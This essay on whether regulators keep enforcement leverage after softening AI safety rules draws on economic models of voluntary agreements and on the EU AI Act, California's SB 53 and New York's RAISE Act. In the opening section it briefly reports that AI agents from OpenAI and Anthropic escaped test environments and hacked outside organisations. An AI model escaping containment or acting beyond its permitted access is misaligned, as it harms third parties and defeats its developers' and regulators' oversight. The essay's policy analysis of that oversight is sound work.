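# Whether regulators can keep enforcement leverage after relaxing safety requirements to reach agreement with AI developers

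## What regulators give up, and what enforcement leverage consists of

Governments usually negotiate safety rules for advanced AI with the companies that will have to follow them. A company can refuse to sign a code or lobby to defeat a bill, so regulators often soften their demands to get a signature or enough votes. A relaxation is any such softening, whether of a requirement's content, scope, start date, penalty or enforcement. The remaining terms are the obligations that still bind the developer afterwards. Officials, lobbyists and scholars disagree about whether a regulator that has relaxed some requirements can still enforce the rest.

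The European Union is now a test of this. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign and follow to show that they meet those duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, promised that for a year from 2 August 2025 its AI Office, which enforces the Act against these providers, would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That year is over, and the Commission can now impose fines. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked outside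 organisations. On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The year of leniency may have given the Commission knowledge and goodwill that it can now use, but it may also have convinced the companies that the Commission prefers talks to fines.

### The parts of enforcement leverage

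Enforcement leverage is a regulator's ability to make compliance the better choice for a developer, given the chance of detection, the size of the sanction and the chance that the regulator uses it. The idea rests on a standard piece of economics. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, describe public enforcement as the work of government agents who detect violations and sanction them, and Heyes (1998) writes down the choice that such agents present to a firm. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *π* the probability that the regulator detects a breach, and *P* the penalty. A firm that cares only about profit, and is indifferent to risk as such, complies if and only if

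*c* ≤ *π* × *P*.

The formula leaves out the regulator's decision whether to punish a breach it has seen, and that decision matters a great deal in practice. *Regulatory dealing*, a paper on American environmental enforcement, starts from the observation that the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it saw. A third term, *q*, can represent the chance that the regulator imposes the penalty once it has seen the breach. The condition then becomes *c* ≤ *π* × *q* × *P*.

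A hypothetical example shows how much compliance can depend on *q*. Suppose a safety commitment costs a developer $20 million a year to keep, the fine for breaking it is $300 million, and the regulator has a 50% chance of detecting a breach. If the regulator is certain to fine a detected breach, the expected penalty is $150 million and the developer complies. If the developer thinks the regulator will impose the fine only one time in ten, the expected penalty falls to $15 million, and breaking the commitment is cheaper than keeping it. The statute is the same in both cases, but the sanction's credibility, meaning how likely the developer thinks the regulator is to carry it out, is lower in the second.

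The remaining part of leverage is what the developer loses by walking away. The inequality compares keeping a commitment with quietly breaking it, but a company in a voluntary arrangement can also leave openly. It stays only if *c* is no greater than the loss from leaving, which is the benefits of the deal plus the burden of the fallback (whatever the regulator can impose if talks fail or the agreement breaks down). A large fine gives a regulator little leverage if companies can escape the commitment by withdrawing.

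For the EU code, this loss is modest. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a signatory can withdraw at any time. A company outside the code must prove compliance another way, such as by analyzing the gaps between its own measures and the code's, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta never signed the code, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, but the Act still binds it, so these terms have applied to it from the start.

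The phrase "enforcement leverage" goes back to the economist Winston Harrington, who used it in a narrower sense in 1988. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model, in which a regulator divides firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves each firm between them according to its compliance record. This movement creates leverage because a firm in the lenient group risks losing its lenient treatment as well as being fined. The wider definition covers this, since losing lenient treatment is itself a sanction and can count towards *P*.

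### Five kinds of relaxation

Several of the best-documented relaxations come from one law, California's SB 53 of 2025, which covers developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. When the new bill neared its final vote, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published a list of what the bill had given up to meet its opponents' concerns. With examples from New York and the EU added, the concessions fall into five kinds:

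- Weaker content: SB 53 lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- Narrower scope: the full duties of SB 53 reach only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, where an earlier version had set the line at $100 million.
- Later start: the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers and border authorities use, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products such as lifts and toys, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules*.
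- Smaller penalty: New York cut the maximum fines in its RAISE Act, a similar frontier law, to a tenth of their earlier level, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million and a repeat at most $3 million instead of $30 million, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.
- Gentler enforcement: the AI Office gave signatories of the EU code their year of good faith.

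These concessions weaken leverage by different amounts. A later start can leave enforcement intact, because the duty, the inspectors and the fine are all still there when the date arrives. The effect depends on whether the delay applies to the duty or to the regulator's powers. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the powers to enforce them applied only from August 2026, so for a year the AI Office could make requests but could not compel companies to comply. A narrower scope changes nothing for the companies still covered, but the regulator loses sight of the others. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The final text replaced that power with an annual report of recommendations to the legislature, so correcting the scope would take a new bill.

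Smaller penalties and gentler enforcement directly affect *P* and *q*. SB 53's full duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so its maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any of them. Even if detection and prosecution were certain, one such fine would not deter a breach that saved the company more than $1 million. Some proposals would also weaken deterrence without changing the maximum penalty. Three business associations asked for a right to cure of at least 60 days, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), which would let a company that the state catches avoid the fine by fixing the breach in time. This would protect firms from ruinous penalties for clerical errors, as the associations argued. But it would also make waiting to be caught the cheapest policy for any breach that a company can fix within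 60 days.

Weaker content is the hardest kind of concession to judge, because some requirements exist to reveal breaches of the others. Dropping the independent audit, unlike dropping a rule about how to test a model, not only removes a duty but also lowers *π* for everything the auditor would have examined. Much of the California list is of this second kind. Contractors lost whistleblower protection. Companies no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and instead give the state confidential summaries. The July draft required companies to report theft or unauthorised modification of a model's core code, but a change on 5 September limited the duty to events that injure or kill someone, as San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reported. A stolen model may cause harm months later and somewhere else, so the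 state could miss the theft when knowing about it would be most useful. Another amendment exempts false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. This affects *q*, since a prosecutor now has to overcome that defence as well as prove that the statement was false.

### Three instruments, and who can punish a breach of each

How much a regulator gives up by relaxing a requirement also depends on the legal form of the deal. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which set out how each company will assess and limit the risks of its models, all began as voluntary commitments. Journalists and employees can embarrass a company that breaks its promise, and a legislature can respond with a law, but no regulator is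 responsible for punishing the breach itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of gaps in AI governance, finds no forum in which the companies must justify their safety decisions. It adds that competition tends to erode such commitments, because rivals can save money by spending less on safety.

Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, and the European Commission says the code creates no obligations beyond those already in the AI Act. The Commission can therefore fine a company for breaching the Act but not for departing from the code, though a signatory that departs from it loses its easiest way to prove that it complies with the Act. If a company under scrutiny offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Act also lets the Commission make them legally binding and close the matter, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does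 the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

A statute gives a named authority the power to punish. For general-purpose models in the EU, that authority is the Commission, which can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in extreme cases order a model off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing to answer a formal request for information is a separate offence. In California, the Attorney General enforces SB 53. New York's Attorney General enforces the RAISE Act, which gives private citizens no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Where a single office decides whether to bring a case, *q* depends heavily on that office's budget and politics.

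A statute can also make a voluntary commitment legally binding. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls this a first step but argues that transparency alone is not enough for a national rule. California can enforce the frameworks but has little say over their content, because each company writes its own and the law sets no particular standard for what goes into it. A developer may also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

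### Three views of a relaxed deal

Defenders of weak first deals focus on what the regulator gains. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid overregulating now while they build the information, authority and competence to regulate later. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar, free-market case for SB 53: a narrow law leaves room for experiment and still gives the state the data it needs. New York's bargain fits this view fairly well. The legislature cut the fines by 90%, but the final act also creates a new office with authority to make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In five years, that authority may be more useful to the state than a $10 million fine it never imposes.

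Winter and Bullock's argument, however, supports only some concessions. They want governments to acquire information and authority early, so their reasoning does not support a deal that gives up audits or incident reports. Regulators also need staff to use their legal authority. California's fiscal analysts expect enforcing SB 53 to cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but only if the Department of Justice hires people for the work.

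Critics answer that companies negotiated because they faced the threat of a stricter rule, and that a concession removes that threat. The digital-rights network EDRi objected on these grounds when the EU reopened the AI Act before its high-risk duties had begun to apply. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) warns that powerful companies will learn to treat the implementation of a law as a second chance to weaken it. According to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the technology lobby group CCIA welcomed the proposed delay and in the same statement asked for "bolder" changes, including a higher computing threshold for the models that count as a systemic risk. This is weak evidence, since trade associations ask for more whatever they have just received. New York is a better example, because its amendment took California's concession as a benchmark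 and brought the fines and revenue threshold close to California's.

A third view is that the size of the concession matters less than whether the regulator can take it back. *Regulatory dealing* models an agency that tolerates violations in some places in exchange for better compliance in others, and such a trade plausibly lasts only while the agency can stop tolerating them. The relaxations differ sharply in how easily they can be reversed. The EU's good-faith year expired on a fixed date, with no vote needed. The EU would have to amend the Act again to bring the high-risk duties forward, and California would need another bill, and a governor willing to sign it, to restore a $10 million penalty. Even when a relaxation expires automatically, the regulator can keep the habits it formed in the meantime. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models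 under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on informal compliance dialogues and expects more of them after August 2026.

The three views imply different outcomes, so evidence can in principle distinguish between them. If the defenders are right, we should see regulators use what they learn under a weak deal to bring cases or tighten the rules. If the critics are right, we should see one concession lead to the next and regulators leave publicly visible breaches unpunished. If the third view is right, companies should comply better with the remaining terms where relief can lapse or be withdrawn than where it is permanent.

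Reading the record this way has two problems. First, regulators who are already weak are more likely to make concessions, so poor enforcement after a relaxation may have the same cause as the relaxation itself. Experiments that randomly assign lenient and strict treatment avoid this problem, but they study students or small firms instead of AI companies. Second, compliance is weak evidence of leverage when it requires little change from the developer. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly on the ground that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already do, and a company that keeps such terms may not be responding to leverage at all. Compliance is more informative when the developer has to give something up. The Commission's decision on OpenAI and Anthropic is an unusually good test of its willingness to act, because both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, which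 largely settles detection, and the law fixes the maximum fine.

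## Models of agreements kept by the threat of a stricter law

Economists first studied this kind of bargain in pollution control. By the 1990s many governments were negotiating with polluting industries instead of legislating. An industry promised to cut emissions by a stated amount, and the government promised to hold back a tax or a standard in the meantime. Schmelzer, in *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, reports about 130 such deals in the European Union in May 1995, lasting five to ten years. Economists call them voluntary agreements, though firms often signed because they expected a law if they refused. Models of these deals treat the terms of the agreement and the threat behind it as separate quantities. This distinction is useful here because a regulator can soften either one, with opposite effects on compliance.

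### What a firm will accept

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli set out the basic model in a 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, and published it the following year as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator and a single firm bargain over abatement, the amount of pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with probability *p*. Write *B* for the agreed level of abatement, *L* for the level the law would require, and *C* for the firm's cost of reaching a given level. In its simplest form, the firm's rule is to accept an agreement that costs no more than the law is likely to cost:

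*C*(*B*) ≤ *p* × *C*(*L*).

This sets an upper limit on how strict the agreement can be. There is also a lower limit, because the regulator will refuse any deal that does less for the public than the chance of a law. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives both limits for a related model, in which the agreement's position between them depends on the two sides' bargaining power.

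Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of abatement is worth 1 to the public and reaching level *B* costs the firm ½*B*². The best level for society is then 1, where the last unit costs as much as it is worth. If the law would require that level but has only a 50% chance of passing, the firm will accept any level up to about 0.71 and the regulator any level from about 0.29 up. If the chance rises to 80%, both will accept any level between about 0.55 and 0.89. Segerson and Miceli also find that the agreed level is generally higher when a law is more likely. But a regulator with no bargaining power gets only 0.55 at an 80% chance, less than the 0.71 that a regulator with all the bargaining power gets at 50%.

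With one firm, some agreement always suits both sides, because each additional unit of abatement costs more than the last. In the example, abating 0.5 for certain costs the firm 0.125, while a 50% chance of having to abate 1 costs it 0.25 on average. The public is also better off with the certain 0.5. A regulator that accepts less abatement than the bill would require may therefore be getting a fair deal, given the risk that the bill fails.

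### Agreements without legal force

That argument assumes that a firm which signs will also comply. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) drops this assumption because, outside a few Dutch and Belgian cases, these agreements are not legally binding. If the firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only ask the legislature to pass the threatened law, which takes time.

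The model starts with its last stage, the law. Legislators want re-election, which takes both satisfied voters and campaign money. They give public welfare a weight of *λ*, between 0 and 1, and contributions a weight of 1 − *λ*. To bring the law down to level *L*, the firm has to contribute *x*(*L*), the lobbying cost, which is just enough to leave legislators as satisfied as they would be with the best law and no money. A weaker law reduces the firm's abatement costs but requires larger contributions. The firm chooses the level that minimizes its total cost, which is where one more unit of abatement would cost it exactly *λ*. The law is the best one for society when *λ* is 1, meaning legislators care only about welfare, and it gets weaker as *λ* falls.

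The fallback therefore costs the firm *C*(*L*) + *x*(*L*), the cost of obeying the law plus the cost of having weakened it. Now suppose the firm has signed an agreement to reach level *B*. Keeping the promise costs *C*(*B*) today. Breaking it brings on the law, but only in a later period, so the firm multiplies that cost by its discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a cost one period from now weighs against the same cost today. The firm complies only if

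*C*(*B*) ≤ *δ*[*C*(*L*) + *x*(*L*)].

This is a version of the condition for enforcement leverage, *c* ≤ *π* × *q* × *P*, in which the penalty *P* is the later law. Glachant assumes that the regulator always notices a breach and responds to it, so *π* and *q* are both 1 and only delay weakens the penalty.

Softening the agreement lowers *B*, which shrinks the left side and makes compliance more likely, whereas softening the law held in reserve lowers *L*, which shrinks the right side and makes compliance less likely. Political debate tends to call both changes concessions. Critics of relaxed deals have a strong case when the regulator has weakened its fallback law, but a much weaker one when it has only asked for less in the agreement.

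### Signing in order to delay

The same model implies that a firm will sign any agreement, however strict, even one it has already decided to break, so the number of signatures does not show how many firms will comply. If the firm refuses to sign, it faces the law now, at a cost of *C*(*L*) + *x*(*L*). Signing and then breaking the agreement delays that cost, which the firm values today at only *δ* times as much. Since *δ* is less than 1, signing always costs the firm less than refusing.

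Schmelzer had found a similar temptation in an earlier two-period game, where a firm can propose an agreement, obtain the government's consent and then ignore it. Patient firms propose agreements and keep them, while with impatient firms the game ends in a tax. The tax costs the firm more than the promised abatement, because the firm also pays it on its remaining emissions. The larger this extra cost, the more impatient a firm can be and still keep the agreement. If the tax costs twice as much as compliance, for example, a firm keeps the agreement as long as its discount factor *δ* is at least 0.5. These results hold only if the firm believes that the government will actually introduce the tax.

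In both models, the number of signatories is a poor measure of a regulator's leverage. Impatient firms gain most from signing insincerely, because they care least about a law that comes later. The EU's code of practice only partly fits this account. The AI Act was already law when the code appeared, so signing could not postpone it, although signatories did get a year of gentler treatment. Meta also refused to sign, which a firm in Glachant's model would never do. Either signing must have had drawbacks for Meta, or refusing must have done it little harm.

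### The quadratic case in numbers

Glachant's conditions simplify with the cost function used above, ½*B*² (the full version has a cost parameter, set to 1 here). The law reaches a level of *λ*, and going through the legislature costs the firm *λ*/2 in total. The firm therefore complies as long as ½*B*² ≤ *δλ*/2, so an agreement holds only up to a level of √(*δλ*). The values of *λ* and *δ* below are illustrative and do not describe any real legislature or company.

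| Situation | *λ* | *δ* | Level the law reaches | Highest level the firm will keep to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signature | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Legislators turn more open to lobbying | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| A more impatient firm | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

At signature, the law would cost the firm 0.32, about 0.20 for abatement and 0.12 for lobbying. Multiplied by the discount factor of 0.81, this comes to 0.26, which is also the cost of reaching an abatement level of 0.72. The regulator can therefore get more abatement from the agreement than from the law, because the firm spends on abatement some of what it would otherwise have spent on lobbying.

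Suppose the parties sign at 0.72 and *λ* then falls to 0.36, perhaps after an election. The law would then cost the firm 0.18, or 0.15 after discounting, while keeping the promise still costs 0.26. The firm therefore breaks its promise, even though the terms of the agreement haven't changed. The regulator goes to the legislature, as it had threatened, and gets a law at 0.36, half of what the firm had promised. In the United States, a federal move to displace state AI laws could weaken a firm's agreement with a state in a similar way.

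The regulator would do better to reopen the agreement and lower it to 0.54, which the firm would keep to and which is well above what the law would give. The regulator could also have asked for only 0.54 in the first place, and the agreement would have survived the election. In both cases, relaxing the terms keeps the firm complying when stricter terms would not. This makes real cases harder to interpret, because an observer who sees a regulator soften its terms and then sees low standards may blame the softening when the cause was a weaker legislature.

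The impatient firm in the last row will keep to no more than 0.56, while the law would give 0.64. The regulator should therefore stop negotiating and legislate. An agreement can achieve more abatement than the law only if *δ* is greater than *λ*. A more public-spirited legislature makes the punishment for breaking an agreement heavier, but it also makes the law better, which leaves the agreement less to add. When *δ* is 0.81, the agreement adds the most abatement at a *λ* of about 0.2, where it raises abatement from the law's 0.2 to 0.4.

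The discount factor *δ* covers the whole wait between the breach and the law. If that wait is two years, a firm that discounts the future by 10% a year has a *δ* of 0.81, and one that discounts it by 30% a year has a *δ* of 0.49. An AI developer that expects the next two years to decide its market position may well be as impatient as the second firm. The regulator can do little about that impatience, but it can shorten the wait. A statute already in force, with powers the regulator can use in months, keeps *δ* higher than a bill not yet written. Relief that the regulator can withdraw without a new law also keeps *δ* higher.

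In practice the regulator does not know *δ*. In Glachant's full model, it knows only the range in which *δ* lies, so it has to weigh a stricter agreement against the risk that the firm breaks it. With the weaker legislature (*λ* = 0.36) and *δ* equally likely to be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.81, the regulator can ask for 0.42 and be sure of getting it, but if it asks for 0.48, it has only about an even chance of compliance. Asking for 0.42 is better for the public on average, and still better than the law. A regulator can therefore have good reason to demand less than it thinks the typical company could bear.

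The revised and published version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant 2007), concludes that such agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. Lobbying on AI is arguably that effective, but the condition on discounting looks doubtful.

Three of the model's simplifications matter for AI, and all of them make agreements look stronger than they would be. First, Glachant's regulator sees at once whether the firm has reached *B*. If the regulator had only a 50% chance of noticing a breach, the ceiling in the first row would drop from 0.72 to 0.51, below the level of the law. Second, the model treats abatement as a single quantity that both sides can measure in the same units, but the safety of an AI system is not such a quantity. Third, a late law in the model still restores a decent outcome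 for every period after it takes effect. Schmelzer makes this explicit by assuming a pollutant that does not accumulate. But if a developer has let anyone download a dangerous AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot take them back when the law takes effect.

### How firms weaken the threat

In the models so far, the firm can influence the threat of a law only by lobbying. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm acts first, voluntarily cutting some pollution before talks begin. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement and, if that fails, asks for a law. The regulator can make the law more likely to pass only by putting effort into evidence and persuasion, and it does so until the expected benefit of a little more effort no longer exceeds the burden. Once the firm has cut some pollution on its own, a law would bring less further improvement,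 so the regulator puts less effort into getting one.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose the regulator's effort gives a law an even chance of passing if the firm has done nothing. (This is the case if a probability of *p* costs the regulator ½*p*².) If the firm first moves to 0.2 voluntarily, the regulator's best choice of effort gives the law only a 32% chance. The most the firm would then accept in an agreement falls by 0.12, from 0.71 to 0.59.

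Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation lowers public welfare when an agreement follows it and raises welfare when the regulator can only legislate. In a variant where the regulator's effort affects the strictness of the law instead of its chance of passing, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. California built SB 53 around safety frameworks that the leading AI developers had already published voluntarily. This order of events matches the model, though the companies also had other reasons to write the frameworks, such as reassuring customers and their own staff.

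However, firms' unilateral efforts do not always grow with the threat of a law. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004), an industry can cut pollution voluntarily to persuade a campaign group that pushing for a law is not worth the expense. When a law is unlikely to pass, a small cut is enough to deter the group. When a law is nearly certain, the industry makes a large cut, because it would have to make one anyway. In between, deterring the campaign is expensive and the law might fail even if the group campaigned, so the industry does nothing. If campaigning costs the group 0.05 in the model's units, and a law would require a cut of 0.5, the industry volunteers 0.17 when a bill has a 15% chance of passing, nothing at 50%, and 0.44 at 90%. A regulator that strengthens a weak threat into a moderate one could therefore see voluntary effort collapse, which would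 not prove that the threat had become less credible.

### More than one firm

When a law threatens several firms, each would prefer that the others do the work needed to prevent it. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding makes an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that when a tax threatens a whole industry unless it meets a joint target, some firms still have reason to take part while the rest free-ride. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* finds that agreements that benefit signatories more than outsiders can last only with a rule on minimum participation. The EU code has no joint target, and the Act binds each company separately, so a developer cannot escape its duties because its rivals have behaved well. Free-riding is a more serious problem for promises that companies make to prevent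 a law that does not yet exist.

Firms also differ in how much they dislike regulation. Manzini and Mariotti (2002), in *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, model a regulator negotiating with several firms at once and derive a "toughest firm principle", under which the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the result. The principle is easiest to see when every firm has to consent, because the others then have no reason to offer more than the most hostile firm will accept. A regulator that keeps softening a text to win unanimous support therefore lets the least willing firm set the terms. It can reduce that firm's influence by letting companies sign one at a time, as the EU did, and going ahead without those that refuse, but it then has to make sure that firms are no better off refusing than signing.

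Most of these models also assume that the regulator wants what is best for the public. Hansen (1997) allows for regulators with other aims and warns that voluntary agreements can then reduce social welfare. Giving the legislature an effective veto over the deal reduces this risk but does not remove it. An official who wants publicity for a deal, or a future job in the industry, may accept terms weaker than the minimum the regulator should accept, and the firm's compliance condition would not reveal this.

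### Models built for AI

Game theorists have begun to model AI regulation directly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, describes this work as emerging. Few of the models deal with a regulator that has relaxed its requirements to get developers to agree, though two come close.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers that lasts about 100 rounds. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves faster, by 50% in the main example. The winner takes a large prize, but a developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, the two developers together earn more by skipping precautions. If it is above about 78%,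 developers take precautions without any regulator. Between those values, both would be better off if both took precautions, but skipping them spreads because developers copy whoever earns more.

Han and colleagues then compare two policies. An institution can slow down every developer that skips precautions, or only those that promised to take them and did not. Punishing every developer that skips precautions suppresses risk-taking even at low levels of risk, where the model counts it as beneficial. Punishing only broken promises avoids this, and at intermediate levels of risk it still makes unsafe conduct considerably rarer. Developers sign even though those who refuse go unpunished, because the developers willing to commit take precautions only if their rival commits too. A company that refuses can skip precautions without being punished, but it then has to race against a competitor that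 is also skipping them.

This source of leverage differs from the threat of a law, and it gives some support to regulators who accept voluntary commitments, provided they punish breaches hard. The size of the penalty matters a good deal. An unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5 and a safe one at 1. If the unsafe developer has broken a commitment, a penalty of 1 cuts its speed to 0.5, so it falls behind. A penalty of 0.5 only brings it level with the safe developer, and it still avoids the safety costs. In the simulations, the smaller penalty gives weaker results in the middle range.

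Conditions in real AI regulation are less favourable in several ways than in the model, which has only two developers, each able to see the other's breaches. The model's penalty slows development, whereas a fine does not slow a rich company. An order to take an AI model off the market is closer to the penalty Han and colleagues describe. Their measure of social welfare counts only the developers' gains and losses. The *Social physics* review gives this some support, since it suggests that many of the worst AI risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. But if a disaster also harms people who have no share in the prize, skipping precautions is good for society under a narrower range of conditions, which weakens the case for leaving non-signatories alone.

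In theory, rivals can restrain each other without any institution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. The threat that both will race later can lead both to hold back now, much as the threat of a law does in Glachant's model. Discounting matters here too, because under certain conditions, including one on the discount rate, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race forever. The racing equilibrium remains even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop. If a regulator relies on competitors to police a relaxed agreement, that restraint can therefore fail completely.

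The remaining model, from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), concerns which company a relaxed rule applies to. A general developer builds an AI model, a specialist adapts it for a use such as medicine, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the product less safe than no rule at all.

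A small example, with made-up numbers and an even split of the revenue, shows why. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and each receives 1 for every unit of final safety. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 and the product reaches 1. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.8, the general developer can add nothing and the specialist will still have to reach 0.8 by itself. This leaves the developer with 0.8, up from 0.75, and the specialist with only 0.16. The rule therefore lowers safety from 1 to 0.8, even though no one breaks it.

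Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.6 and the final product must reach 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84, which is more than either earned without regulation. Neither would have done that much on its own, because each ignores how much its safety work benefits the other. In such a case, companies might welcome the requirement, and a regulator that drops it to win their agreement gives up something they had reason to want.

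Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties, so everyone in their model complies and enforcement is not an issue. They also assume that buyers pay for safety. Regulation can backfire only if the general developer would have invested in safety without being told to, and it may not do so if the market does not reward safety. The model also assumes that the general developer and the companies that adapt its technology are separate, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell finished products as well as models for others to adapt.

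Even so, the result is a reason to consider which companies a relaxation exempts, as well as how much regulation it removes. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses, many of which fall on companies further down the supply chain, and kept its duties for developers of general-purpose models. In Laufer and colleagues' numerical example, rules on the general developer alone slightly raise safety in all three uses. The pattern to avoid is the opposite, in which model developers win an exemption while light duties remain for the hospitals and employers that adapt their models.

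## The order of concessions and relief that can be withdrawn

In the models above, the parties fix the terms of an agreement when they sign it. A regulator can also make the terms depend on how the developer behaves afterward. Under revocable relief, the regulator relaxes a requirement but withdraws the relaxation if the developer breaks the remaining terms, so a developer in breach loses its concession and also pays a fine. How well this works depends on when the regulator grants each concession and how easily it can withdraw one.

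### Leniency as something to lose

The idea comes from Harrington (1988), *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, which tried to explain why American firms obeyed pollution rules most of the time although the authorities rarely punished violations. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, repeats Harrington's figures for Connecticut, where officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, at an average of $221.

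Harrington's regulator cannot raise the fine above a fixed maximum, so it relies on moving firms between two groups. It rarely inspects the lenient group, and when it finds a violation there, it moves the firm to the strict group without fining it. It inspects the strict group more often and charges violators the maximum fine. A firm returns to the lenient group only when an inspection finds it complying.

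Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs a firm 10 a period and the maximum fine is 8. If the regulator treated all firms alike, this firm would never comply, even if an inspector came every period. Suppose instead that the regulator inspects the lenient group 20% of the time and the strict group 60%. In the strict group, breaking the rules still saves the firm 5.2 after an expected fine of 4.8. But a firm that complies has a 60% chance of returning to the lenient group. With a discount factor of 0.9, that chance is worth about 6.6, which is more than 5.2, so the firm complies until it returns. It spends a quarter of its time in the strict group and never pays a fine.

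The firm also breaks the rules the other three quarters of the time. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that sorting firms this way adds nothing if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies pays the same in either group, so moving it to the strict group is no threat. Partial compliance may be acceptable for smoke, where the yearly total matters most, but much less acceptable for AI safety if a single careless release could do serious harm.

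Harrington assumes that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) finds that his conclusions may not hold without these assumptions. AI regulators know little about what safety work costs a developer.

Leniency can also work across rules, as in *Regulatory dealing*. In Heyes's example, obeying each of two rules costs a firm 15, and the fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator punishes every breach, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator offers to overlook one breach as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm accepts and pays 15. The danger is that the regulator makes the same offer to a firm that would have obeyed both.

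Both schemes require the regulator to control its own leniency. Heyes notes that private lawsuits can make compliance worse under them, because a firm gains less from the regulator's good opinion if outsiders can still sue it. New York's RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue, which removes one check on a passive Attorney General but also leaves that office free to reward good conduct.

### A worked example of withdrawal

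Revocable relief can produce full compliance where Harrington's scheme cannot, because the relaxed terms save the developer money even when it complies with them. Suppose complying with a strict rule costs a developer 16 per period and complying with the relaxed terms costs 10. The regulator detects a breach with probability 0.25 and fines the developer 8 for it, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

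If the regulator cannot withdraw the relief, a breach saves the developer 10 and brings an expected fine of 2, so the developer breaks the terms. Now suppose the regulator always responds to a detected breach by permanently restoring the strict rule from the next period. This costs the developer 6 more in every future period. Discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period, these costs total 6 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 54 today. The expected loss from one breach is then 0.25 × (8 + 54) = 15.5, which is more than the 10 saved, so the developer complies.

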